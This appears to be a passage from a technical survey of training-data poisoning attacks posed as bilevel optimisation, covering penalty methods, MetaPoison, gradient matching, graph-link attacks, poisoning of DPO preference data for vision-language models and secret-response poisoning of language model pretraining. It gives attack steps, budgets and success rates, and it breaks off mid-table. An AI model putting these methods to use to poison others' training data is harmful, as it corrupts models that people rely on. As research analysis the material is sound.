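In the toy example the attacker maximises (θ − 2)², so F in the penalised objective is −(θ − 2)². At p = 4, training alone gives θ = 2.4. With γ = 10, the penalised minimum is at θ = 2.5 and the estimated hypergradient is 0.2 instead of the true 0.16. With γ = 100, the minimum is at 2.408 and the estimate is 0.163. With γ below 2, the attacker's term outweighs the penalty and θ diverges. The penalised solution overstates the damage, because 2.5 is further from 2 than any model the victim would get by training on this poison. The damage therefore has to be measured on a newly trained model.

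Mehra and Hamm tested the method on logistic regression with 1,000 MNIST images. In one test the attacker wanted low accuracy on all digits, and in the other wanted the model to classify images of 8 as 3. The attacker could change a poisoned image by any amount. The table gives the results with 4% poison; the back-gradient figures come from the 2017 experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy on all digits (87% without poison) | 8s classified as 3s |
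|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 84.9% | 24.4% |
| Back-gradient attack | 81% | 35% |
| Implicit formula with an iterative solver | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| Penalty method | 72.7% | 61.2% |

The implicit and penalty methods did about equally well, as expected, since both approximate the same hypergradient. The penalty method took about half the time but was sensitive to the initial value of γ. With 6% poison, an initial value of 10 brought accuracy down to 67.6%, while 1 left it at 73.4% and 100 left it at 72.0%.

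The published version of the paper adds a clean-label attack with one poisoned image, meant to make a classifier mistake a particular dog for a fish or a particular fish for a dog. Mehra and Hamm used a fixed, pretrained network to turn images into features and retrained only a simple classifier on top. Their attack needed less distortion than an earlier one that did not use the bilevel problem. However, they kept the earlier attack's objective as an extra term, so the experiment doesn't show how well the bilevel part would work alone. The inner problem was also convex, which made it far easier to solve than training the whole network.

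A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the gradient also vanishes at maxima and saddle points. Mehra and Hamm therefore add some of the ordinary training loss when they update θ, and reduce its weight over time.

Another drawback is that the penalty imposes one condition for every parameter of the model. Shi and Gu, in *Improved Penalty Method via Doubly Stochastic Gradients for Bilevel Hyperparameter Optimization*, pick one condition or a small batch at random for each update. They calculate that the work per update then no longer grows with the number of parameters. This seems too optimistic for deep networks, because computing the gradient with respect to a single weight in an early layer still requires backpropagating through all the later layers.

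BOME, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalises excess loss instead of the gradient. The excess is L(p, θ) − L(p, θ∗(p)), the current loss minus the lowest loss for that poison. BOME estimates θ∗(p) by taking a few training steps from the current θ and then treats the result as fixed, so it needs only first derivatives. Ignoring the result's dependence on p is justified near a minimum, where small changes in θ have almost no effect on the loss. BOME sets the weight of the penalty at each step so that the excess keeps falling, instead of raising γ on a schedule.

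This makes BOME useful where second derivatives are hard to obtain. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* uses a similar method to find a harmful model of the agent's environment, then uses a separate stage to look for poisoned data that would lead training towards that model.

### Reusing the last solution

An attacker can warm-start both the victim's model from its previous parameters and the linear solver from its previous solution v. Single-loop methods go further and take just one training step between poison updates.

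Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, tested how much this reuse matters. The victim was a logistic regression with a penalty, trained on 45,000 MNIST images. The attacker could alter 9,000 of them, each by a Euclidean distance of at most 5, to raise the loss on 15,000 validation images. Each method was limited to a total of two million gradients and Hessian-vector products, counted per example. Grazzi and colleagues tried 200 random settings for each method, chose the one that did the most damage on the validation images, and trained a new classifier on the resulting poisoned data.

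| Method | Reuses trained parameters | Reuses v | Training steps per poison update | Test accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | Yes | No | 418 | 76.8% |
| Amigo | Yes | Yes | 155 | 78.0% |
| BSGM | No | No | 287 | 78.1% |
| ALSET†, full training set | Yes | Yes | 1 | 83.0% |
| ALSET†, random batches | Yes | Yes | 1 | 90.8% |
| ALSET, random batches | Yes | No | 1 | 90.9% |

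The two best attacks reused the trained parameters, but their advantage over BSGM was small. Across the ten best settings of each method, accuracy averaged 80.0% and 79.3% under these two attacks and 80.9% under BSGM, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.9 points. The number of training steps mattered much more. All three single-loop attacks also reused the previous parameters but took only one training step, and they did far less damage, especially when that step used a random batch of 90 images.

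This fits a result by Grazzi and colleagues, who prove that a method without warm starts can match the best comparable warm-started methods in how fast the number of samples it needs grows as the required accuracy increases. The proof covers inner problems in which every training step brings different starting points closer together. Logistic regression with a penalty has this property, but neural networks generally don't.

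For an attacker with one surrogate model, a warm start takes almost no extra memory. In meta-learning it can be impractical, because each task has its own solution. In one experiment by Grazzi and colleagues, storing a solution for each of 7.6 million possible tasks would have taken 122 GB.

### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu and colleagues combined warm starts with the implicit formula in an attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent, or TGDA. It is the attack from the earlier running-time comparison in which a generator network turns clean images into poisoned ones. Each update has two parts:

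1. The attacker computes the hypergradient at the victim's current parameters, using conjugate gradient for the linear system, and takes one step on the generator's weights to raise the validation loss.
2. The victim's model takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data.

The generator receives an image and its label, and leaves the label unchanged. Before the attack, Lu and colleagues train the generator to reproduce clean images, which gives the outer problem a good starting point. Without this preparation, the attack lowered a three-layer network's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.57 points, compared with 1.50 points with it.

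Warm starts also helped the attack here. When the victim's model was restarted from its clean, pretrained weights at each update, the three-layer network lost 1.27 points instead of 1.50, and a convolutional network lost 0.80 instead of 1.11. With 20 attacker steps for every training step, the three-layer network lost 1.71 points, but the attack needed ten times as much computation as in the standard setting.

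On CIFAR-10 with 3% poison, TGDA reduced accuracy by 4.29 points on a small convolutional network and by 5.54 points on the larger ResNet-18. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight GPUs, with the data split into eight parts.

In March 2026 Liao and colleagues reran TGDA with KFAC in place of conjugate gradient. They also tested BOME and an attack that changes only labels. The budget was again 3%, and the table gives averages over five runs.

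| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA with conjugate gradient | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 2.78 points, 0.7 hours | 5.40 points, 0.4 hours | 2.22 points, 0.4 hours | 1.52 points |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.48 points, 7.3 hours | 3.99 points, 3.2 hours | 1.63 points, 3.0 hours | 0.05 points |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 2.04 points, 21.5 hours | 3.44 points, 6.2 hours | 2.15 points, 5.9 hours | 0.17 points |

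KFAC did the most damage in every case and took about as long as BOME. On the convolutional network, KFAC was more than three times as fast as conjugate gradient.

It is surprising that KFAC nearly doubled the damage on logistic regression, because conjugate gradient should find a more accurate hypergradient there, given enough iterations and data. This is probably because the attack used batches of 1,000 images and stopped conjugate gradient early. In a different experiment, Liao and colleagues used hypergradients to give less weight to mislabelled examples, and the gap between the two methods on a linear model nearly disappeared as the batches grew.

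The comparison on CIFAR-10 also depends on how well the older attack performed. Conjugate gradient lowered accuracy by 2.04 points in the 2026 study, less than half of the 4.29 points Lu and colleagues reported for a network of the same type. KFAC's 3.44 points is also below the original figure. Clean accuracy differed (64.3% against 69.4%), so the training conditions were not the same. KFAC did better than conjugate gradient within that study, but it has not clearly beaten the best published result for TGDA.

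Liao and colleagues compared memory use on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, again with mislabelled training data, but did not report it for poisoning. KFAC used slightly more memory than a method that ignores curvature, and less than conjugate gradient or the Neumann series. When all layers were trained, a run on one dataset took 1,988 seconds with KFAC, 4,610 with three iterations of conjugate gradient and 8,729 with ten terms of the Neumann series. The method that ignores curvature took 1,039 seconds but produced a less accurate classifier.

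In another test, the attacker could slightly alter every CIFAR-10 training image to make the data useless for training. KFAC reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.4% to 42.3% in 3.8 hours, while conjugate gradient reduced it to 78.2% in 11.5 hours. But a simpler attack that optimises an easier objective, without solving the bilevel problem, reduced it to 32.7% in less than half an hour, so a better approximation to the hypergradient is of limited use here.

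### What the implicit formula leaves out

Implicit methods assume that the model is near a minimum and that the Hessian there has a usable inverse. Both assumptions are more plausible for a small inner problem than for a whole network, and the BERT experiments are consistent with this. When Liao and colleagues trained only BERT's last layer, choosing example weights with KFAC raised accuracy on their three datasets by 17.5, 4.9 and 12.8 points over training without the weights. The gains were 3.1, 2.7 and 9.0 points when they trained all twelve layers.

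Damping makes the linear system solvable but doesn't recover the missing information. In the earlier example of the model ax + by, slight damping gives almost the same derivatives that led the attacker to weaken the attack.

The formula also can't be used to tune the learning rate. The condition ∇L(p, θ) = 0 doesn't contain the learning rate, so M and therefore the hypergradient are zero, even if a different learning rate would lead to a much better model. The same is true of the starting weights, the order of the data and the number of training steps. The formula can be used to tune a penalty strength, because that is part of L.

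L also depends on the poison, so the formula gives a hypergradient for it. But this hypergradient describes only how the poison shifts the minimum that training has already reached. It does not show whether a different poison would have led training to another minimum.

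## Short unrolled training from meta-learning

Meta-learning offers a cheaper way to differentiate through training, which is to unroll only a few steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used it to find starting weights from which a network learns a new task quickly. Their method takes one or a few gradient steps on a task's handful of training examples, measures the loss of the updated network on other examples from the same task, and differentiates this loss through the steps. With one step and a learning rate of α, the updated weights are

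θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

and the outer objective is the loss at θ′, summed over many tasks. The derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is I − αH, so an outer update needs one Hessian-vector product per task and no long record of training. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

A few steps suffice in meta-learning because the network later adapts to a new task through the same short training that the outer problem simulated. Poison, by contrast, must still work after a full training run. The victim networks in the MetaPoison experiments trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), or about 80,000 steps.

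### What a short unroll leaves out

The earlier ridge regression, with one coefficient w and a poison point at u = 1, shows the error that a short unroll causes. The trained coefficient is 4/7, and its true derivative with respect to u is −0.306. With a learning rate of 0.05, one training step replaces w with 0.3w + 0.4, and replaces the derivative z = dw/du with

0.3z − 0.05(4w + 2),

starting from z = 0.

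| Steps unrolled | Estimate of dw/du, starting from w = 0 | Estimate of dw/du, starting from the trained w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.214 |
| 2 | −0.210 | −0.279 |
| 3 | −0.267 | −0.298 |
| Full training | −0.306 | −0.306 |

When training starts from the trained coefficient, each extra step multiplies the error by 0.3. The estimates that start from zero are worse because they also measure the poison's influence at coefficients far from the final one. All six estimates have the right sign, so the attacker would still raise u.

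A short unroll works less well for a model with many parameters. Like a Neumann series with few terms, it misses most of the derivative in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If a network has both steep and flat directions, a short unroll therefore changes the hypergradient's direction as well as its length.

*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) gives the general analysis. The method trains the model to the end but backpropagates through only the last K steps, so it stores only K states. If the training loss is strongly convex around those steps, with curvature at least α, and the learning rate γ is small enough, the hypergradient's error shrinks in proportion to (1 − γα)ᴷ. In the ridge example above, 1 − γα is the factor of 0.3.

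They tested this by giving each training image its own weight to find mislabelled digits. The classifier trained for 100 steps. Going back through all 100 gave a test accuracy of 88.33%, going back through five gave 88.05% in about half the time, and going back through one gave 87.50%. In another experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten characters from one example each. The error fell exponentially with K only when the training loss included a penalty on the weights, so the result gives little assurance about a deep network whose loss has many flat directions.

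Shortening the training itself is a cruder approximation than shortening the backward pass. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned learning rates to minimise the loss after a limited number of steps. Even with 100 steps, the chosen rates were too low by several orders of magnitude for a full training run. A low rate reduces the loss at once by quickly damping random fluctuations in steep directions, but it slows progress in flat directions, which matters more later. Wu and colleagues make an exception for learning from a few examples, where the real training is also short. This exception does not cover poisoning, so changes to the data that help the attacker within a few steps could be useless by the end of training.

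### How MetaPoison works

MetaPoison, the 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, nevertheless unrolls only two steps. The attacker picks a target photograph and a wrong label for it, then selects training images that already have this label and alters them slightly. Before the attack starts, the attacker trains 24 surrogate networks to different stages, so that one has just started and another has trained for more than 20 epochs. Each outer step then goes as follows:

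1. For each surrogate, the attacker copies the weights, takes two training steps on data that include the poison, and measures the loss on the target with the wrong label.
2. The attacker averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average through the two steps, and updates the poison.
3. If a change to an image exceeds the allowed limits, the attacker reduces it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Every surrogate trains for one more epoch without the poison. Any surrogate that has passed the last stage starts again from new random weights.

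The attack takes 60 of these outer steps. The training steps use small batches, and the attacker repeats the two-step calculation on new batches until it has covered the whole training set.

The table lists what each part corrects and how Huang and colleagues tested it.

| Part | Problem it addresses | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrolled steps | Unrolling all of training takes too much computation and fits the poison to one particular run | One step did worse, two to nine did about equally well, and twelve did slightly better |
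| 24 surrogates at different stages, with averaged losses | Poison computed on one network fits that network's weights at that moment | Poison from a single surrogate did not work; the gains levelled off at about 24 |
| Restarts | The attacker does not know the victim's starting weights | 60% success with restarts, 51% without |
| Limits on changes: 8 out of 255 for pixel values and 0.04 for a shift in colours | A person might notice the altered images | Limits of 2 and 0.02 still allowed some successful attacks |

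The truncation bias remains after averaging over stages. In the ridge example, surrogates that have trained for zero, one and two steps have coefficients of 0, 0.4 and 0.52. Two further steps from each give derivatives of −0.210, −0.258 and −0.272. Their average is −0.247, still about a fifth short of the true value. However, averaging favours poison that pushes the network in a useful direction at every stage, and these pushes can add up over a whole training run.

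One test shows the effects of short unrolls adding up over full training. Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the training images and used a loss that falls below zero once the network gives the target the wrong label. During optimisation, the average loss after the two unrolled steps fell from about 9 to 4 and then stopped improving, so two steps of training on the poison were not enough to change the label. Yet many networks trained fully on the same poison mislabelled the target. The poison also kept improving for up to 200 outer steps, although the loss on the surrogates had levelled off after about 25, so that loss is a poor guide to when the attack is finished.

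Huang and colleagues cite the theorem of Shaban and colleagues in support of the short unroll. The theorem is weak support because it assumes strong convexity around the last steps of a finished run, while MetaPoison starts from partly trained networks and by default uses no penalty on the weights. Huang and colleagues also argue that numerical errors build up over long unrolls, and that an exact hypergradient for one random run overfits to that run. The tests with different numbers of steps are better evidence, but they stop at twelve steps, far short of 80,000.

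### Results on CIFAR-10

An attack counts as successful only if the victim gives the target the attacker's chosen label, except in the table's last row, where any wrong label counts. The training set has 50,000 images.

| Experiment | Poisoning budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pretrained network that the attacker knows | About 25 images (0.05%) | 100% |
| Training from scratch, three architectures | 1% | 40–90% |
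| Google Cloud AutoML | 0.5% | More than 15% |
| Training from scratch, poison spread over all ten classes | 10% | 40–50% |
| Training from scratch, hiding a target from its own class | 10% | 95–100% |

Fine-tuning was the easiest case, because the attacker computed the poison on the same pretrained weights that the victim started from. An earlier attack makes poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal features. It worked in this setting only after its designers blended a faint copy of the target into every poisoned image, a step that MetaPoison did not require.

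To test MetaPoison on models trained from scratch, Huang and colleagues used ten target images per pair of classes and trained six victim models on the poison for each target. With a 1% budget, ResNet-20 classified the target birds as dogs in 72% of cases. The earlier attack failed at every budget. MetaPoison's success rate dropped sharply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, although even a single altered dog photograph occasionally worked on ResNet-20. Validation accuracy hardly changed except at the 10% budget.

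To vary the budget, they optimised 5,000 poisoned images together and drew smaller sets from them. In one comparison, 500 images drawn this way worked better than 500 optimised on their own. The poisoned images therefore do not all have to appear together to work, and an attacker who gets only some of them into the training set loses less than one might expect. The results for small budgets come from optimising far more images than the victim received.

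Poison transferred between architectures, but unevenly. Images computed on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks, a small convolutional network and VGG13. Images computed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet-20. To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which VGG13 lacks, may keep the poison from overfitting to the surrogate.

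The Google Cloud test was harder because the attacker could not see the architecture or the training procedure. Huang and colleagues reused the poison images crafted on ResNet-20 and trained 20 models on the service, two for each target. The attack succeeded just over 15% of the time, which is low, but the attacker knew nothing about the victim beyond its training data.

MetaPoison was much weaker as an indiscriminate attack and raised the overall error by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints, because the poison has to change the outputs on many images at once. This is consistent with the earlier observation that a large network can easily fit its training data and still get one chosen image wrong.

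Geiping and colleagues later reran the attack against victim models trained more realistically, with random crops and flips, momentum and a penalty on the weights. At a 1% budget, it succeeded in 42.5% of cases on ResNet-18 and 35% on a six-layer network, with standard errors of 8 and 11 percentage points. The networks, targets and limits on the changes also differed from the original experiments, so the training procedure may explain only part of the drop. Still, success rates from the original setting do not carry over directly to ordinary training.

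### What the attack costs

Geiping and colleagues express the computation in epochs of normal training. Each outer step needs two epochs for the unrolled steps and one for the ordinary training of each surrogate, and they double the total to allow for differentiating through the unrolled steps. With 60 outer steps and 24 surrogates, this gives

3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs.

Training the surrogates to their starting stages takes additional epochs. The paper gives 253, for a total of 8,893, but the sum it writes out, 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 23, is 276, which makes the total 8,916. The doubling also slightly overstates the count, since the ordinary epoch involves no unrolling. Counting that epoch once would reduce the 8,640 to 7,200.

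Huang and colleagues count 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes, excluding the ordinary training and the pretraining. They report about 6 GPU-hours for 500 poisoned images.

By the higher count, the attack takes as much computation as about 45 training runs of 200 epochs. If each exact hypergradient took as much computation as five such runs, 60 outer steps would take the equivalent of 60,000 epochs, nearly seven times as much. MetaPoison needs much less computation than differentiating through full training, but it still repeatedly trains on the whole dataset, even when the attacker alters only a few images. Geiping and colleagues estimate that attacking a ResNet-18 on ImageNet this way would take more than 500 GPU-days. Their own attack, gradient matching, does not use unrolling.

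### Attacks on graphs

Unrolling all of the surrogate's training is practical if the victim's model is small. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) attacks models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The model is given the whole graph but the labels of only 10% of the nodes, and has to predict the rest. The attacker adds or removes links to make these predictions less accurate.

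A link is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it gradually. Zügner and Günnemann treat links as continuous when they compute the hypergradient, but they add or remove whole links when they change the graph. They train a surrogate, a simplified graph network, for 100 steps and differentiate the attacker's objective back through all of them, which gives a number for every pair of nodes. A large positive number means that adding a link between the two nodes should help the attacker, and a large negative one means that removing the link should. They make the most promising change, start a new surrogate from random weights, and repeat. The attack may not isolate a node or noticeably change how many links nodes typically have.

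The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes, so the strongest version of the attack predicts them with a model trained on the clean graph, then tries to raise the loss computed against those predictions.

On Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 links, changing 5% of the links raised the error of a standard graph convolutional network from 16.6% to 24.5%. This took about 400 changes, each with its own surrogate. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, changing 5% of the links made the graph networks less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the links.

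The experiments also show why differentiating through training matters. The graph is an input when the model makes predictions, so here the direct effect of the poison is not zero. An attack that used only this effect, as in the first-order shortcut from meta-learning, raised the error on Cora-ML to only 17.2%. A separate test, with 25% of the links changed, showed that most of the damage is in the learned weights. A network trained on the clean graph was 83% accurate on the altered one, down from 85%, while a network trained on the altered graph was only about 50% accurate even on the clean one.

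Zügner and Günnemann also trained the surrogate for only ten steps and found that the attack could still significantly reduce the victims' accuracy. The table shows the error of three kinds of victim after the attacker changed 5% of the links. Column networks are another type of graph network, and DeepWalk learns a description of each node without using labels.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | 10 surrogate steps | 100 surrogate steps |
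|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Graph convolutional network | 16.6% | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| Cora-ML | Column network | 17.3% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 20.3% | 31.5% | 28.1% |
| CiteSeer | Graph convolutional network | 28.5% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| CiteSeer | Column network | 28.3% | 32.7% | 32.2% |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 34.8% | 45.6% | 34.6% |
| Political blogs | Graph convolutional network | 6.4% | 17.4% | 22.5% |
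| Political blogs | Column network | 7.6% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
| Political blogs | DeepWalk | 5.3% | 16.8% | 59.0% |

Shorter unrolled training clearly did more damage in three cases and clearly less in four. The victims all have different architectures from the surrogate, so simulating the surrogate's training more faithfully does not necessarily produce better poison for them. But on the political blogs, the longer unroll did more damage to every victim.

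Memory limits the attack to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics processor, mainly because the attack computes a number for every pair of nodes. The full unroll also has to store the weights from each training step. A variant avoids storing them by treating the weights at each step as fixed and adding up the direct gradients from all the steps. On Cora-ML, this variant raised the graph convolutional network's error to 21.8%, an increase about two thirds as large as the full unroll's.

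### Preference data

Developers often train language models on preference data, where each example has two answers and a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poison DPO training for models that answer questions about images. Their attacker slightly alters some of the images and leaves the questions, answers and preferences correct.

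This attack is formulated as a bilevel problem, but differentiating through all of DPO takes too much computation and memory, so it replaces DPO with a single training step from the model's public starting weights. It then uses a linear approximation of the attacker's objective around those weights. The updated model drops out of the calculation, so there are no steps to unroll, whereas MetaPoison uses truncated unrolling. The result is a form of gradient matching, in which the attacker makes the training gradient of the poisoned examples point in a direction that serves the attack.

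A one-step approximation is easier to justify here than for training from scratch, since the attacker knows the starting weights and the victims train for only two epochs. Jian and Yang also derive a guarantee for longer training by gradient descent. The guaranteed progress per step is the initial agreement between the training gradient and the attacker's gradient, minus a penalty that grows with the number of steps. After enough steps the guarantee no longer holds, though the attack may still work. In their experiments, the attack made models give the attacker's answer on up to 98% of new target images when 2% of the preference data was poisoned.

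## Replacing the two-level problem with a simpler one

Gradient matching, which Jian and Yang used on preference data, comes from *Witches' Brew*. Geiping and colleagues start from an attacker with no restrictions, who would add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label. Training would then lower the loss on that pair along with the rest of the data. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but gradient descent responds to an example only through its gradient, so an ordinary-looking image whose gradient is similar to that of the mislabelled photograph should have a similar effect.

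### Matching gradients

Let a be the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. Let g be the sum of the training gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker alters the images to minimise

1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The objective leaves out the gradients' lengths because these vary so much during training that small changes to images could not match them at every stage. For small, narrow networks, however, minimising the squared difference between the gradients gave a stronger attack.

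Both gradients come from a single network trained on clean data, whose weights stay fixed. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks training images that already have the attacker's label and gives each a small random change.
2. At every update, the attacker shifts, crops or flips the images at random, as the victim's training probably will.
3. The attacker differentiates the objective with respect to the pixels, updates them, and undoes any change beyond the allowed limit.
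4. After 250 updates, the attacker starts again from new random changes. Out of eight attempts, the attacker keeps the one with the best match.

The loop trains no network and processes only the poisoned images. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, 2,000 updates process as many images as 20 epochs of training. Doubling this to allow for the second differentiation gives 40 epochs. The total is then 40 epochs plus the training of one clean network, compared with nearly 9,000 epochs for MetaPoison.

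Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical theorem to explain why the attack can work. Suppose the victim takes gradient steps with learning rate α, and K limits how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. The attacker's loss falls at every step where

αK < cosine × ‖a‖ / ‖full training gradient‖,

with the cosine now measured between a and the full training gradient. (The paper's proposition has this ratio upside down, but its proof has it the right way round.) If the angle also stays clearly below 90° from some step onwards, a shrinks to zero, and training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

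This is a weak guarantee, because the attacker matches gradients at only one set of weights, but the theorem requires a match at almost all the weights that training passes through. A stationary point may also have a high loss. Measurements during training are more convincing. On poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the average cosine similarity for a ResNet-18 stayed positive throughout training, while on clean data it was positive only in the first phase.

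The earlier model ax + by shows that gradient matching at the starting weights can favour a poison that works well for the first step but produces a worse final model for the attacker. The model trains from a = b = 0 on the poison point (1, p) with response 1, and the attacker wants b = 1. At the starting weights, the cosine between the two gradients is p/√(1 + p²), which is 0.71 at p = 1 and 0.95 at p = 3, so gradient matching favours p = 3. But full training ends at b = 0.5 for p = 1 and only b = 0.3 for p = 3, because a smaller b can fit the poison when p is larger, and training stops sooner.

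### Results on images

The table compares success rates on CIFAR-10 at a 1% budget. The victim models were trained from scratch with random crops and flips, and each figure is an average over ten targets, with eight models per target. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope make the poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal features.

| Victim | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Poison Frogs | MetaPoison |
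|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 86% | 79% | 53% | 35% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 4% | 1% | 43% |

The pixel limit was 16 out of 255 for ResNet-18 and 32 for the smaller network, except for MetaPoison, which did better there with 16. A separate benchmark has 100 fixed cases and a stricter limit of 8. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of these cases on ResNet-18, while four earlier attacks succeeded in none.

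The random shifts and crops in the second step of the attack make the poison much more effective against victims that augment their training images. When the attack left them out, the poison worked every time on victims that trained on unaltered images, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that used crops and flips. Including them raised that 32.5% to 91%.

On ImageNet, the attacker can download a trained network instead of training one. With a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 images, and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded on a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. This figure is rough because Geiping and colleagues tested only ten targets, with one victim each. Computing the poison took less than four GPU-hours, compared with the estimate of over 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison.

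Filtering out unusual images hardly helped. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a 4% poisoning budget, an outlier filter removed 500 images from the poisoned class, and 248 of them were poisoned. Removing 500 at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones.

### Matching gradients with text

Pixels can change gradually, but text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted gradient matching to language model pretraining. The poisoner is a dataset owner who wants to find out whether a developer has trained on the dataset. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens. The poisoned texts have to teach the model the response without the prompt and response appearing as a sequence anywhere in the data.

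The objective is again the cosine between the gradient of the loss on the secret response and the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a poisoned text. To make this objective differentiable with respect to the text, Bouaziz and colleagues replace each token with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. They then give the model the weighted average of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the weights so that they behave like a random choice of token but still have a gradient. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a text of 256 tokens has about 12.6 million adjustable numbers. After the optimisation, the owner draws real tokens according to the weights, so the gradient of the resulting text only approximates the optimised one.

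The owner computes the poison on a pretrained model of the same architecture, and the developer's model starts from different random weights. To detect the poison, the owner checks how often the secret tokens are among the model's 20 most likely continuations. A secret token is on that list by chance about once in 2,500 tries. With four secret tokens, the probability that all of them are on the list by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

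Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a probability of this size with a 360-million-parameter model when 0.003% of the training tokens were poisoned. A simpler attack, which places pairs of prompt and response tokens in random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best. With longer responses and less than 0.005% poison, the probability fell below 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison did not noticeably affect the standard benchmark scores of the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

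These tiny probabilities measure how certain the detection is, and are a poor measure of how strongly the poison changes the model. A secret token in twentieth place counts as a success, although the model would rarely produce it. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better than the optimised poison. The optimised poison is indirect because a developer can stop a model from repeating its training data word for word.

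### Choosing a bad model first

Another way to avoid the inner problem is to choose in advance the parameters that training should end at. For a convex loss, training ends where the gradients of the clean data, the poison and any penalty add up to zero. The attacker can compute the clean-data and penalty gradients at the chosen parameters, then find poison whose gradient cancels them, without any training.

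In the earlier ridge regression, the attacker adds a point (u, −1) with u between 0 and 3, and the gradient is zero when

(6 + u²)w − 5 + u = 0.

If the attacker wants w = 0.4, solving this equation for u gives about 1.59. Getting w = 0 would require u = 5, which is not allowed, although two added points at u = 2.5 would do it. An attacker can easily choose a model that no poison within the budget can produce. The original bilevel problem avoids this because it considers only models that some allowed poison leads to.

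Koh and colleagues call the chosen model the decoy parameters. To find candidates, they take test examples on which the clean model has a high loss, reverse their labels, add several copies of these examples to the clean data and train on the result. The reversed labels mostly agree with the clean model's predictions, so the decoy should fit the clean training data nearly as well while making more mistakes on the test set. They produce many decoys, compute poison for each, and keep the one whose poison does the most damage after training.

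Given decoy parameters, the KKT attack (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum) chooses poison to minimise the squared length of the summed gradient at those parameters. For a support vector machine, this problem is convex once the attacker has fixed how much of the poison goes to each class, and the attacker can try many splits.

A theorem in the same paper shrinks the problem much further. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, copies of two points, one per class, can produce any model that any set of poison points can produce. This holds if the region that the filter allows for each class is fixed and convex, and if fractional copies are allowed. In the Enron spam data, a 3% budget allows 124 poison emails with 5,116 word counts each, so the theorem reduces the number of values to optimise from about 634,000 to about 10,000.

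Crowding the poison into two places also helps it get past some filters. A filter that removes points far from their neighbours keeps a poisoned point that has dozens of copies next to it.

### Three attacks against five filters

Koh and colleagues compared the KKT attack with two others. One of these, the influence attack, is an ordinary bilevel attack based on the implicit formula, except that, like the KKT attack, it uses only two distinct points.

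The min-max attack replaces the attacker's objective, test loss, with the total training loss on clean and poisoned data. Test loss is usually close to the loss on clean training data, which can't exceed this total. The attacker then maximises the same quantity that the victim minimises, so for a convex loss the two levels become one convex problem. The attack repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poisoned data, and takes a training step.

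The flaw in this substitution is that the total loss can be high just because the model fails to fit the poisoned points, which then do no harm. Koh and colleagues correct this by allowing only poisoned points with a low loss under the decoy parameters. Without this constraint on the attack, a filter that removes high-loss points held the error on Enron to 10%.

The attacks optimise word counts as fractions and then round each one up or down at random. This rounding moves points away from the centre of their class and towards the filter's limit. A count of 0.5, for example, becomes 0 or 1, so its average square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Koh and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding.

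In the experiments, the victim used one of five filters to remove 5% of each class. Two measure a point's distance from the class centres, and the other three use its loss, its nearest neighbours, and how well a few main directions in the data describe it. The attacker didn't know which filter the victim would use. The table gives the results on Enron with 3% poison, where the clean error was 3%.

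| Attack | Error if the attacker knows the test set | Error if the attacker does not | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes to reach 17% |
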